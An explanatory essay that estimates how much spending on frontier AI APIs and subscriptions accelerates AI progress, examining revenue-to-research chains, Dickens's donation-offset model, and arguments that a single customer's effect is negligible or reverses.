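# How much spending on frontier AI APIs speeds up AI progress

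## The chain from an API bill to earlier AI capabilities

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most programs that use these models send requests over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents, which run the model and send back its answer. The interface for these requests is called an application programming interface, or API. Developers usually charge for API access by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than an average English word, and they count both input and output. API spending is what customers pay developers for this access. Some of that money may go towards training the next models, in which case it brings more capable AI slightly closer, though people disagree widely about how much closer.

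Suppose a small company charges a law firm a monthly fee for a program that summarises contracts. Each time a lawyer uploads a contract, the program sends the text to a frontier model, and the model's developer bills the company for the tokens. Sometimes the company buys access through a cloud company instead. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google both resell Anthropic's models through their own marketplaces. These bills can be large. *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (Willison, 2026) cites an August 2025 press report that two coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion revenue.

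Developers also sell flat-rate subscriptions, which earn them nothing extra for additional requests within the plan's limits. Willison, a programmer, paid $200 a month for two such plans and in 30 days used tokens that would have cost about $2,180 at API prices. But Anthropic now charges enterprise customers $20 per seat per month plus API prices for whatever they use, and OpenAI made a similar change in April 2026. Much of what companies spend on AI for their own staff therefore rises with use, as an application's API bill does.

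### Why a builder might ask

Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, argues that paying for a large language model (LLM) subscription makes more powerful AI systems arrive slightly sooner, because frontier companies spend some of their revenue on developing them. Dickens counts this speed-up as a harm because he thinks a superintelligent AI would have a good chance of killing everyone. Someone who expects mostly benefits from advanced AI would count it as a good, but the size of the effect doesn't depend on which view is right.

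The question is most awkward for people who build a product in order to do good. The machine learning lab Ought, for example, built Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to help people review scientific literature, in the hope of improving how people reason. After Ought published its plans for 2022 and beyond, a reader asked whether Elicit might speed up research on AI capabilities more than on AI safety. Ought granted that Elicit could contribute something to capabilities, but expected it to reduce the overall risk.

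Paying for an API could speed up AI progress by adding to the developer's revenue, whatever the product is for. A million dollars in API fees from a hospital adds as much to that revenue as a million from a video game maker. So a builder could be right that nobody will use the product for AI research and still have reason to wonder whether paying for the API contributes to AI progress.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, describes the general mechanism as a "compute feedback loop", in which "better AI begets more revenue begets more compute begets better AI". This is hard to dispute for revenue as a whole, because companies that earned nothing would struggle to keep buying chips on the present scale. But a single customer's bill may not change what a developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue does.

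### The extra dollar and the average dollar

If a developer earns $10 billion and spends $4 billion on compute for research, it spends an average of 40 cents per dollar of revenue on research compute. The marginal effect is how much one more dollar of revenue changes its research spending.

The marginal effect of a dollar of revenue on research spending can differ greatly from the average, even if the average stays at 40 cents. If this developer has already bought every chip it can get for the year, the extra dollar goes into the bank and adds nothing to research compute, at least for now. If investors decide how much to put in by looking at sales, one more dollar of revenue may attract several dollars of new capital, and research spending may rise by more than the customer paid.

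Anyone deciding whether to spend money on an API needs to know the effect of each extra dollar. Company accounts show totals, which yield only averages, so estimating the marginal effect usually means starting with an average and judging how much the marginal effect differs from it.

### Four links

An API bill first has to cover the compute used to answer the customer. Running a finished model to produce answers is called inference, and the cost of the compute for it is the serving cost. If a dollar of API spending takes 40 cents of compute to serve, the share left after serving is 0.6. Serving is a large expense. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029. Anthropic said the deal let it raise usage limits for its API and its coding agent, which Willison reads as a strong hint that the capacity is for inference and not for training.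 Spending on serving keeps the API running but doesn't directly fund research. Anthropic's accounts now make it possible to estimate the share left after serving.

The developer can spend the remainder on research compute, salaries or marketing, or save it. Research compute is all the compute a developer uses to develop models, including experiments, failed runs, the generation of training data and the final training run, which produces the released model. Press reports of a model's training cost often cover only the final run, so they understate the cost of the whole research effort. Pass-through is the number of extra dollars the developer spends on research compute for each extra dollar left after serving. It is zero if the developer saves the money, one if it spends all of it on research compute, and more than one if the revenue attracts enough outside capital.

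The third link is from research compute to better models. More research compute can improve models through a bigger training run or through experiments that find better algorithms. Effective compute combines both, and is defined as physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer that doubles its chips and finds algorithms that need half the computation for the same result has four times the effective compute. The strength of this link is an elasticity, the percentage change in effective compute caused by a 1% change in research compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, 1% more research compute would bring 0.5% more effective compute.

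The fourth link converts the gain in capability into time saved, which is how much earlier a given level of capability arrives because of the extra spending. Capability is rising anyway, so an extra dollar mostly brings forward abilities that would have arrived later without it. The time saved equals the gain in capability divided by the rate at which capability was already growing, so a given gain saves less time when the field is moving faster by itself.

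Dickens uses a different chain, which runs from revenue to the company's valuation, and then to the capital it can raise and spend. Dickens then divides the extra spending by the total spending of frontier AI companies. This deliberately ignores what share goes to research, which makes the calculation easier because outsiders don't need to know how the companies split their budgets. But it also counts a dollar spent running a chatbot the same as a dollar spent training its successor. If revenue mainly pays for more serving, the chain will overstate the effect on research. The route through valuation still matters, and it belongs to the pass-through link of the four-link chain.

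### The chain as one product

The first two links and the size of the existing research effort combine into a single expression:

fractional rise in research compute = net spending × share left after serving × pass-through ÷ total research compute

Net spending is the part of an application's API spending that developers would not have received if the application had not existed. Total research compute is the dollar amount developers spend on research compute over the same period as the bill. Estimates of the effect on one developer's progress should be based on that developer's total, and estimates for the frontier as a whole on the sum over all frontier developers, which gives a smaller fraction.

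The figures in this example are invented for easy arithmetic. An application adds $1 million a year of net API spending, and half of that, $500,000, is left after the cost of serving the model. Pass-through is 0.4, so spending on research compute rises by $200,000 a year. If developers spend a total of $20 billion a year on research compute, that is a rise of one part in 100,000. Multiplying this fraction by the elasticity gives the fractional gain in effective compute, and dividing that gain by the growth rate of effective compute gives how much earlier capabilities arrive, in hours or minutes.

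Because the terms multiply, an error in one of them changes the result by the same factor. If pass-through were 0.1 instead of 0.4, for example, the result would be a quarter as large. If any of the three terms in the numerator is zero, the effect is zero. The expression also assumes that the bill is small relative to the whole market. A customer who spent billions could change the price of chips or a developer's plans for new data centres, and the calculation would be wrong because it holds these fixed.

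### Net spending can be far below the bill

Without the product, some of the law firms in the earlier example would have bought a competing contract tool. If that tool also runs on a frontier model, the money still reaches a frontier developer, perhaps a different one. Other firms would have given their lawyers direct access to a chatbot, and a few would have used a tool that runs on a freely downloadable model, for which frontier developers may receive nothing. The rest would have had people do the summarising.

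If the application pays $1 million a year in API fees, but customers who account for $700,000 of this would otherwise have generated the same spending through other products, net spending is $300,000. It could be negative if the application replaces a rival that uses more tokens, or if it draws customers away from the developer's own more expensive product. The second case is a real possibility in coding, where Anthropic's Claude Code competes with Cursor and Copilot, which have both been large buyers of Anthropic's API.

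Buyers seem to switch easily between suppliers. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites OpenRouter data showing that Google's Neon model, released in late November 2026, was already gaining market share in early December. This evidence bears only indirectly on switching between the applications that use these models, but it suggests that demand for AI tends to survive the loss of any one product. If so, net spending is probably a small part of the bill for an ordinary application in a crowded market, but it may be close to the full bill for a product that brings in people who would not otherwise have used AI.

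The share of an API bill that would have reached developers anyway depends on each product's competitors, so no general figure applies. The chain therefore takes net spending as given. A builder who believes that 90% of the money would have reached developers anyway can multiply the bill by 0.1 and start from there.

### How large the market is

Developers and the press usually describe revenue as a run rate, which is the revenue from a recent short period, often a month, extended to a full year. The combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $6.5 billion a year later. You and Bye calculate that it rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $105 billion by August. It thus roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew by a factor of 3.5 in about eight months of 2026. Most of the 2026 increase came from Anthropic, whose run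 rate went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July.

These figures are rougher than they look. For a company growing this fast, the run rate is well above the revenue it has taken in. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, for example, was $16.3 billion. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only the part it receives, so Anthropic's reported revenue can include money that the cloud company keeps. The total includes subscriptions as well as API fees, and it excludes Google.

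Growth since August has been uneven. Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of about $81 billion as of the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures that Forlini cites. The two run rates total about $130 billion.

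A single customer's bill of $1 million a year equalled about one part in 2,100 of the two companies' combined run rate at the start of 2024, and one part in 105,000 by August 2026.

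## The view that each dollar buys a proportional share of AI progress

On the proportional view, a customer who supplies 1/100,000 of the money spent on AI causes 1/100,000 of the resulting speed-up. People who worry about advanced AI but want to use it have reasoned this way since at least 2023. They have mostly applied the reasoning to $20 subscriptions, but it applies equally to an API bill.

### Small shares of a large total

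Michigan Public (2026) put the number of OpenAI's subscribers at about 50 million in June. If each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $12 billion a year. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) gives OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026 as $35 billion, so these subscriptions would make up about a third of it. Together, these payments surely make a visible difference to OpenAI, though each subscriber could say that their own $240 a year does not.

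One objection is that developers buy computing capacity in large blocks, so they don't order a slightly bigger data centre for each new customer. This makes the effect of one customer's bill harder to predict, but it doesn't make the expected effect smaller. Suppose a developer orders another $1 billion of research chips each time its annual revenue passes a multiple of $2.5 billion. A customer paying $1 million a year has a 1 in 2,500 chance of tipping revenue over a threshold and causing a $1 billion order. The expected addition is therefore $400,000, or 40 cents per dollar paid, the same as if the developer spent 40% of every dollar on chips.

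This works because the developer in the example places the same order at every threshold, which makes the marginal effect of a dollar equal to the average effect. The proportional view is right only when the two are equal, and a shortage of chips, for example, would make them differ.

Credit for the spending is also hard to divide. OpenAI expects to spend about $45 billion of investors' money in 2026 on top of its revenue. If those investors would not have invested without the revenue, then both the customers and the investors made that $45 billion available. Shares that add up to 100% are a convenient way to split a total, but a customer can't necessarily infer from them what would have happened without the payment.

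### Matching the fee with a donation

*Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* (Ladish, March 2023) describes a plan to pay OpenAI $20 a month for two years and donate the same total, $480, to organisations working on AI risk. Half went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, and half to GovAI, which studies AI policy. Ladish thought OpenAI was scaling up its models recklessly. Ladish called the subscription "not a lot of money" for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but wanted to acknowledge contributing something. If OpenAI spent $500 million a year on training, a year's subscription of $240 would be about one part in two million.

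Ladish did not advise others to stop paying. Ladish thought language models had become so useful for research and writing that conscientious people who gave them up would be at a real disadvantage, including in work on AI alignment and policy. By contrast, one participant in the online discussion *What would stop you from paying for an LLM* refused to pay any developer, arguing that all of them were taking part in an unsafe race, and accepted the minor personal loss.

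Ladish said there was no principled reason for the one-to-one ratio, which was just an obvious number for people to settle on. Ladish also doubted that rough estimates of the harm would help much in setting offsets. The offsets also had a social purpose, since a public donation shows that the donor cares enough about the problem to pay for it, which may help others coordinate.

Some readers replied that the harm from one subscription was negligible. Another thought that matching the fee was far too little, arguing that alignment research lacked ideas and talent more than money, so a dollar helped OpenAI more than it helped alignment researchers. Ladish had also suspected that GovAI was not badly short of money, but Ben Garfinkel of GovAI replied that it did expect a shortage of funds to limit hiring and new work.

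A much lower ratio came up in a discussion that Watts started on the Effective Altruism Forum. Watts wanted to pay a safety organisation $15 to $25 a month to run a freely downloadable model, so that the money wouldn't go to a frontier developer. A commenter replied that $10 a year to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for reducing catastrophic risks, would more than offset a $20 monthly subscription. That is a ratio of 1 to 24. The commenter hadn't worked it out carefully, but described how one could: treat the $20 as money the company found on the ground, and assume that a given percentage increase in safety spending cancels the same percentage increase in capabilities spending. This gives

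donation = payment × safety spending ÷ capabilities spending

If the world spends $30 million to $100 million a year on safety and $66 billion on capabilities, a donation of 11 to 36 cents would offset a $240 annual subscription. Ladish would donate $240 to offset the same subscription. Most of this gap comes from how people calculate the offsetting donation, so we can infer very little from it about how much they think a subscription speeds up AI.

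### Dickens's model

Ladish doubted that a calculation would help, but Dickens attempted one two and a half years later. The model is written in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with ranges of possible values instead of single numbers.

The first step is to estimate how much a dollar of revenue adds to a company's valuation. Dickens thought the effect could be almost zero, since investors are betting on future products and may not care much about current sales. It could also be large, since Anthropic had recently raised money at 36 times its revenue. Dickens chose $7 as a middle estimate because it was the typical ratio of valuation to revenue for a startup in 2025, and attributed the rest of Anthropic's multiple to high hopes for later products. Investors care more about growth than about revenue, but Dickens pointed out that an extra dollar of revenue this year is also an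 extra dollar of growth over last year.

Dickens then assumed that companies raise and spend capital worth 5% to 20% of their valuation, so an extra $7 of valuation leads to $0.35 to $1.40 of extra spending. Dividing this by $66 billion, the amount Dickens expected AI companies to spend in 2026, gives the fraction by which the dollar raises total spending.

The last step multiplies that fraction by the cost of cancelling all the harm AI companies do. Dickens guessed that the AI safety community spends $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough to cancel the harm. This puts the cost between $300 million and $10 billion.

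The table below shows the model calculated by hand, using the low end, midpoint and high end of each range Dickens gives.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation added by $1 of revenue | $7 | $7 | $7 |
| Share of valuation raised and spent | 5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Extra spending | $0.35 | $0.875 | $1.40 |
| Expected AI spending in 2026 | $66 billion | $66 billion | $66 billion |
| Cost of offsetting all the harm | $0.3 billion | $3.6 billion | $10 billion |
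| Donation that offsets $1 | $0.002 | $0.05 | $0.21 |

The Squiggle model gave a median of $0.06 per dollar, close to the middle column, and a mean of $0.87. Dickens decided to act on the mean and rounded it up to a dollar for simplicity, which is the ratio Ladish had picked without a calculation. Dickens therefore decided to donate an extra $240 a year.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

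The result is equally likely to fall above or below the median. The mean is the average over all the possibilities, and a few very high values can raise it a lot. If nine out of ten equally likely cases came to 6 cents and the tenth came to $8.16, the median would be 6 cents and the mean 87 cents.

Dickens's model multiplies several uncertain numbers together, which tends to produce a long tail of high values. Such results often follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the result follows a bell curve. If the model's output has roughly this shape, the published mean and median determine the rest of the distribution. The chance that the right donation is 87 cents or more would be only about one in eight, and the top 5% of cases, those above about $2.70, would account for three quarters of the mean.

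The ranges in Dickens's text are too narrow to produce a mean of 87 cents. With every range at its high end, the donation is 21 cents, and replacing the revenue multiple of 7 with Anthropic's 36 raises it to $1.09. The mean is nearly as high as this most extreme case in the text. Squiggle allows values outside a stated range, since it treats "5 to 20" as covering 90% of the probability, but the stated ranges would still give a mean only about 1.5 times the median, or about 2.5 times if the revenue multiple has a 5% chance of exceeding 36. The published mean is more than 14 times the median. The code presumably uses wider ranges than the text, most likely for the revenue multiple, for which Dickens gives a middle estimate but no explicit range.

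This matters because people are likely to remember the 87-cent figure, which depends almost entirely on unlikely cases. It is still the right kind of number for someone who wants to offset the expected harm, provided that those cases are modeled realistically, but it shouldn't be read as evidence that a subscription speeds up AI a lot. The cost of offsetting the harm has by far the widest range of those Dickens states, with a high end 33 times its low end. Dickens called this cost the hardest number to estimate, and it has no bearing on how fast AI advances.

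### The $66 billion of spending

Dickens based the 2026 spending figure of $66 billion on the money that developers raised in 2025: $13 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and perhaps $10 billion for xAI. Dickens assumed that these three companies account for half of all AI spending and that the money would last 18 months. The three sums total $63 billion, so these assumptions give $126 billion over 18 months, or $84 billion a year. Leaving out Anthropic would give about $67 billion a year, though the near match with Dickens's figure may be a coincidence.

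The error makes little difference. Using $84 billion lowers the mean from 87 cents to 68 and the median from 6 cents to about 5. More seriously, both figures turned out to be far too low.

According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more in 2026 than it takes in, roughly 80% above its own forecast. With $35 billion of revenue, that means it would spend about $80 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's operating expenses were $10.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.5 billion in the third. These expenses include some non-cash costs, such as $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. If Anthropic's expenses in the fourth quarter are similar to those in the third, the two companies will spend about $125 billion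 in 2026, not counting Anthropic's first quarter. If they make up half of the total, as Dickens assumed for these two and xAI, the total is about $250 billion, nearly four times Dickens's estimate.

Counting the largest technology companies' capital spending would give a much larger number. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) plan for 2026 and gets as much as $828 billion. Some of that pays for chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, so adding it to their spending would count the same chips twice. Much of the rest goes on data centres for ordinary cloud customers or on equipment that will last for years. So $250 billion seems a more sensible figure for Dickens's purpose, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

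Using $250 billion instead of $66 billion for AI spending lowers the fraction of that spending that a dollar represents. If everything else stays the same, the mean donation falls to about 23 cents per dollar and the median to under 2 cents. But if AI companies spend four times as much, cancelling the harm may also cost more, and if it costs four times as much, the donation doesn't change.

### How much spending a dollar of revenue adds

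Dickens had little evidence for the ratios in the first two steps, and fundraising in 2026 provides some. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, when its run-rate revenue had just passed $47 billion. The amount raised was 6.7% of the valuation, which was about 20 times revenue. Dina reports more than $100 billion raised at a valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic's stock market listing in November, again about 7%.

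OpenAI's rounds vary more. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) implies that OpenAI raised 4% of its valuation in October 2024, 13% in March 2025 and 14% in the round it closed in March 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon will invest $35 billion of that last round only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. Without that money, the 14% drops to 10%. By December OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion, less than 2% of a $1.25 trillion valuation.

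So Dickens's range of 5% to 20% fits most single funding rounds. But a company can raise money several times a year, and Dickens doesn't say what period the range covers. Anthropic also raised $30 billion in February (Willison 2026), which brings its total for the year to at least $195 billion, or 13% of its valuation at listing.

Dickens deliberately set the multiple of 7 well below the actual ratio of about 20, because an extra dollar of revenue may raise the valuation by less than the average dollar does. Between May and November, Anthropic's valuation rose by about $16 for each extra dollar of run-rate revenue. This suggests 7 might be too low, though many other changes in those months could have affected the valuation.

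When both ratios are averages for the same company, multiplying valuation per dollar of revenue by capital raised per dollar of valuation gives capital raised per dollar of revenue. For Anthropic's May round, this was $65 billion raised over $47 billion in revenue, or $1.38. OpenAI expects to spend about $1.29 of outside money in 2026 for every dollar of revenue. Both figures are near the top of Dickens's range of $0.35 to $1.40. But both are averages, so they don't show that investors would have put in less if revenue had been slightly lower. Companies also don't immediately spend everything they raise. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, more than eight times its operating expenses for the quarter.

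The model also leaves out the customer's own dollar, which the developer can spend in addition to the capital it attracts. With the middle inputs, a dollar of revenue leads to $0.875 of spending from new capital, or $1.875 including the dollar itself. Dickens left revenue out of total spending as well, since the $66 billion comes only from fundraising, and the two omissions nearly cancel. For OpenAI in 2026, $0.875 out of $45 billion of outside money is about one part in 51 billion, and $1.875 out of $80 billion of total spending is about one part in 43 billion.

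Similar reasoning applies to the share of spending that goes to research, which Dickens chose to ignore. If developers put 40% of their total spending and 40% of any extra spending into research, extra spending raises research spending by the same proportion as total spending. Ignoring the research share makes the model wrong only if the two percentages differ, as they would if new revenue mainly paid for serving models to customers.

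Without its last step, the model comes closer to estimating an effect on speed. With Dickens's middle inputs, a customer who pays $1 million a year raises AI spending by one part in 75,000. If the customer's own money counts and total spending is $250 billion, the increase is one part in 133,000. Converting either figure into a length of time would require knowing how much capability the spending buys and how fast capability is already growing, and the model includes neither.

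## The view that the effect is negligible or even slows research

When OpenAI began offering GPT-4 to subscribers for $20 a month in 2023, people worried about AI risk debated online whether paying was a bad idea. Several thought one subscription made no real difference, and a few suggested it might slow research. They were mostly discussing subscriptions, and not all of their reasons apply to an API bill, which can be thousands of times larger.

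### One customer is too small to notice

A $240 annual subscription is about one-billionth of the roughly $250 billion that AI companies may spend in 2026. One forum commenter advised people not to worry about paying for a subscription, and thought that giving $10 a year to a safety fund would more than offset it. But this commenter still accepts that the effect is proportional to the subscription's share of spending, and adds only that the share is tiny.

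A tiny share of something very large can still matter. Suppose a year of AI spending raises by one percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A $240 payment that contributed one billionth of that risk would account for 0.08 expected deaths, which most people would not call negligible for that amount of money. Someone who expects AI to save millions of lives could do the same calculation with the opposite sign. Anyone who claims that a payment has almost no effect for its size needs to explain why an extra dollar does much less than the average dollar.

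In an answer to the forum question *How should one feel morally about using chatbots*, Brendan Long argued that a shortage of money doesn't hold back the big AI companies, because if OpenAI needed another billion dollars it could sell a billion dollars' worth of stock. Subscriptions probably raise the price of that stock, but this only means existing shareholders give up a smaller part of the company. For example, a developer worth $100 billion that wants $1 billion for research has to sell 1% of itself. If extra revenue raises its value to $101 billion, it sells 0.99%, and its research budget is $1 billion either way.

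This argument holds only if the developer has set its research budget without regard to revenue and investors are willing to fund it. Anthropic seems close to this position. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. But OpenAI's difficulty in raising $20 billion in December suggests that not every developer can always count on investors.

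Investors also look at a company's customers before they buy its stock. One participant in *What would stop you from paying for an LLM* guessed that subscriptions help OpenAI more by showing growth and willingness to pay than through the money itself. If nobody paid, OpenAI could hardly sell a billion dollars of stock whenever it wanted, so revenue must matter below some level. Long's argument is right only if developers' revenue is now far enough above that level.

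Long would also think differently about a customer whose payments were significant to OpenAI, a boycott big enough for OpenAI to notice, or a person whose use led others to use ChatGPT. Few builders spend enough to be significant to OpenAI, but nearly all are trying to get other people to use AI. Long doubted that anyone could increase use much given the existing hype, which implies that builders add little net spending.

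### Developers buy compute in large steps

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure, under contracts that mostly start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years. A customer who spends a few thousand dollars a month seems unlikely to change contracts of this size.

One reply is that a customer with a small chance of triggering a large order has an expected effect proportional to their spending. In the earlier example, where the developer placed a $1 billion order at every $2.5 billion of revenue, a customer paying $1 million a year added an expected $400,000 in orders. This assumes that the customer has no idea how close the developer is to its next order.

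Now suppose the customer knows that revenue will land within a particular $500 million band. Four out of five such bands contain no threshold, so the customer's spending in them adds nothing. In the fifth, the customer has a 1 in 500 chance of triggering an order, and the expected addition is $2 million. The average over the five bands is still $400,000. Large steps therefore reduce the expected effect to zero only for customers with good evidence that their spending won't push revenue past the next threshold, and outsiders rarely have such evidence. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third, more than two whole steps in the example, and Mowshowitz considered that growth disappointing.

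Rounding works the same way. One person in the 2023 debate worried that $60 a quarter might be enough to push OpenAI's figures up to the next round number and motivate someone to work harder. If a planner rounds revenue forecasts to the nearest billion, nearly every $1 million customer will leave the forecast unchanged, but about one in a thousand will raise it by $1 billion.

The expected-value reply fails if revenue doesn't determine the size of the next order. A developer that already buys every chip its suppliers can deliver won't get more by passing a revenue threshold. If a developer has already signed contracts for the next two years, a bill paid today may affect only the orders after that. Some of the capacity Anthropic has reserved starts between 2028 and 2031. A delayed effect isn't zero, but it may come too late to matter to someone who expects the decisive AI systems before then.

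### Customers and researchers compete for chips

Some participants in the 2023 debate wondered whether paying customers might take computing capacity away from research, though the person who suggested it called the idea far-fetched. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, this happened at OpenAI after it launched an image generator in March 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that demand was more than the company could serve. OpenAI therefore moved "a bunch of compute" from research to serving users, which Brockman described as "sacrificing the future for the present".

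If this happens, a customer has two opposite effects on research, and the net effect per dollar of API spending is:

change in research compute = share left after serving × pass-through − serving cost per dollar × share of serving compute taken from research

Suppose serving takes 40 cents of each dollar and the developer takes all of that compute from research. Once it can get more chips, it spends 40% of the remaining 60 cents on research compute. Research loses 40 cents' worth of compute now and gains 24 cents' worth later, a net loss of 16 cents. If only a quarter of the serving compute comes from research, research loses 10 cents' worth and still gains 24 cents' worth later, a net gain of 14 cents. With these figures, the customer's spending slows research only if more than 60% of the serving compute comes from research.

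API spending slows research only if chips are scarce and the developer responds to the shortage mainly by cutting research. Developers have other choices. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic capped usage during peak hours, which reduced the capacity available to customers. OpenAI has said that more compute would have brought faster customer adoption and revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*, which suggests that it was leaving some demand unmet. When a developer is already selling all the capacity it has set aside for customers, a new customer mostly displaces another. Revenue and research compute then stay about the same, so the effect is close to zero but not negative.

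Serving customers can even leave more compute for research. According to an Axios source, Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. If Anthropic buys chips to meet daytime demand, it may be able to train models on them at night. Running short of compute also gives a developer a reason to order more chips. OpenAI published a diagram in which more compute leads to better products and more revenue.

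Brockman called the decision to move compute "very painful", so it was probably unusual. In early 2026, responding to reports that OpenAI was favouring ChatGPT over other research, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that foundational research still used most of the company's compute, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI had quietly wound down some projects unrelated to language models, and a senior employee said they had felt like "a second-class citizen". Customer demand may therefore affect which research a developer does more than how much compute research gets. If the favoured work is on language models, that could speed up frontier models even while other research suffers.

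### A developer with good income may feel less pressure

One suggestion from 2023 was that if GPT-4 was already earning billions, OpenAI might see less reason to risk money and a safety disaster by training GPT-5 quickly. OpenAI then depended on venture capital, which a reader of Ladish's post on donation offsets considered inherently short-term. The reader suggested that steady product income might give OpenAI other options and make it less reckless, but thought such income probably couldn't compete with venture funding.

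Either idea holds only if a developer wants the next model less as its income grows. Anthropic's prospectus suggests the opposite. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that its business will lose to rivals if this fails. A company in that position can't relax after a year of good sales, because its customers may leave when a competitor releases a better model. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as treating a slowdown as something the whole industry would have to do together.

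OpenAI slowed some of its training in August 2026. Its *Pacing our model development* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it intended to release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. But OpenAI said it did this to allow time for work on safeguards, and in the same newsletter it wrote that a more diversified business supports greater investment in compute and research. Income may have helped a little, since a company short of money might have found it harder to pause, but it's hard to see how one more customer would have made the pause longer.

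A developer might also spend some of its extra income on making AI safer. Dickens considered this in a first draft but rejected it, seeing no strong reason to expect higher revenue to increase total spending on alignment. Even if it did, API spending would help on balance only if the extra safety work outweighed the faster progress.

### What careful people would give up

Ladish thought that careful people would lose too much by giving up these tools. Thomas Kwa, who answered the same question as Long, reported a productivity gain of several percentage points and did not think a boycott was feasible or among the best ways to help the world. By this argument, paying is justified even if it does some harm, as long as the person's work does more good.

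For an individual, the benefit can easily be much larger than the payment. Suppose a safety researcher whose work is worth $150,000 a year becomes 3% more productive with a $240 subscription. That adds $4,500 of safety work, while offsetting the harm would take a donation of only about $209, even using Dickens's mean estimate. But the subscription should be compared with the next best tool rather than with no tool. If a freely downloadable model would have given the researcher two thirds of the gain, the subscription adds only $1,500 of safety work. That is still far more than $209, but people whose jobs have nothing to do with reducing risk can't count their extra output as a safety benefit.

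Another answer, from a user named Alexei, rejected the productivity argument as "laughable and ironic" given where the technology might lead. Alexei did not use chatbots and did not plan to start. Alexei responded to the claim that one more subscriber makes little difference by saying that a consumer has no other leverage. That is true of someone acting only as a consumer, but the safety researcher also has some influence through their work.

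A builder's API bill grows with the number of customers, most of whom may be doing work unrelated to AI risk. Whether the product does more good than harm then depends largely on how those customers use it.

### What Elicit's makers have said

Ought made a version of this argument for Elicit in 2022. Ought reasoned that Elicit could greatly affect AI capabilities only if it was very useful to researchers, in which case it should also be very useful for AI safety. Ought planned to shift the balance further toward safety by supporting safety researchers, but admitted that it was "not doing this very well" yet.

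A tool that is equally useful to each person in two fields can still have a much larger effect on the field with more people. The tool may also be more useful in one field than the other. In the discussion of *The plan for Elicit*, one user reported that Elicit felt far more useful for general machine learning and capabilities work than for alignment. As far as the user could tell, it didn't cover the two forums where much alignment research appears, and the user mostly stopped trying it for alignment after a few searches found nothing.

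When Ought took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022, one reader asked whether the team believed that Elicit would not meaningfully speed up research towards artificial general intelligence. Apparently no one answered, but Ought's co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller promised that the team would study Elicit's effects and adjust its plans if the harms outweighed the benefits.

These statements concern what people do with Elicit, not the money its makers pay for models. Ought was already an OpenAI customer by then, as one of the first users of its service for fine-tuning GPT-3 (training the model further on a customer's own examples). In 2022 Ought was a non-profit that felt no obligation to succeed commercially. By April 2026 Elicit had investors, and it had enterprise agreements with about 30% of the 20 largest pharmaceutical companies, which used it mainly to estimate how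 cost-effective drugs are.

Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an update to those investors, argues that society can either slow down AI development or use early AI systems to speed up its preparations. The second option has an effect closer to that of a slowdown the more AI helps with planning and coordination relative to the risk it adds. By this reasoning, Elicit could speed up AI a little and still leave people better prepared, if it speeds up their planning more than its API spending hastens the danger. But the update does not estimate the effect of that spending, and it concedes that health economics is not the most central field for managing the arrival of advanced AI.

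## The view that revenue speeds AI up by more than its share

If a payment helps a developer produce a better model, that model may earn more, and the developer can spend part of the extra income on the next model. A proportional share counts only the first round of spending, so on this view a customer who supplies 1/100,000 of the money could speed AI up by noticeably more than 1/100,000.

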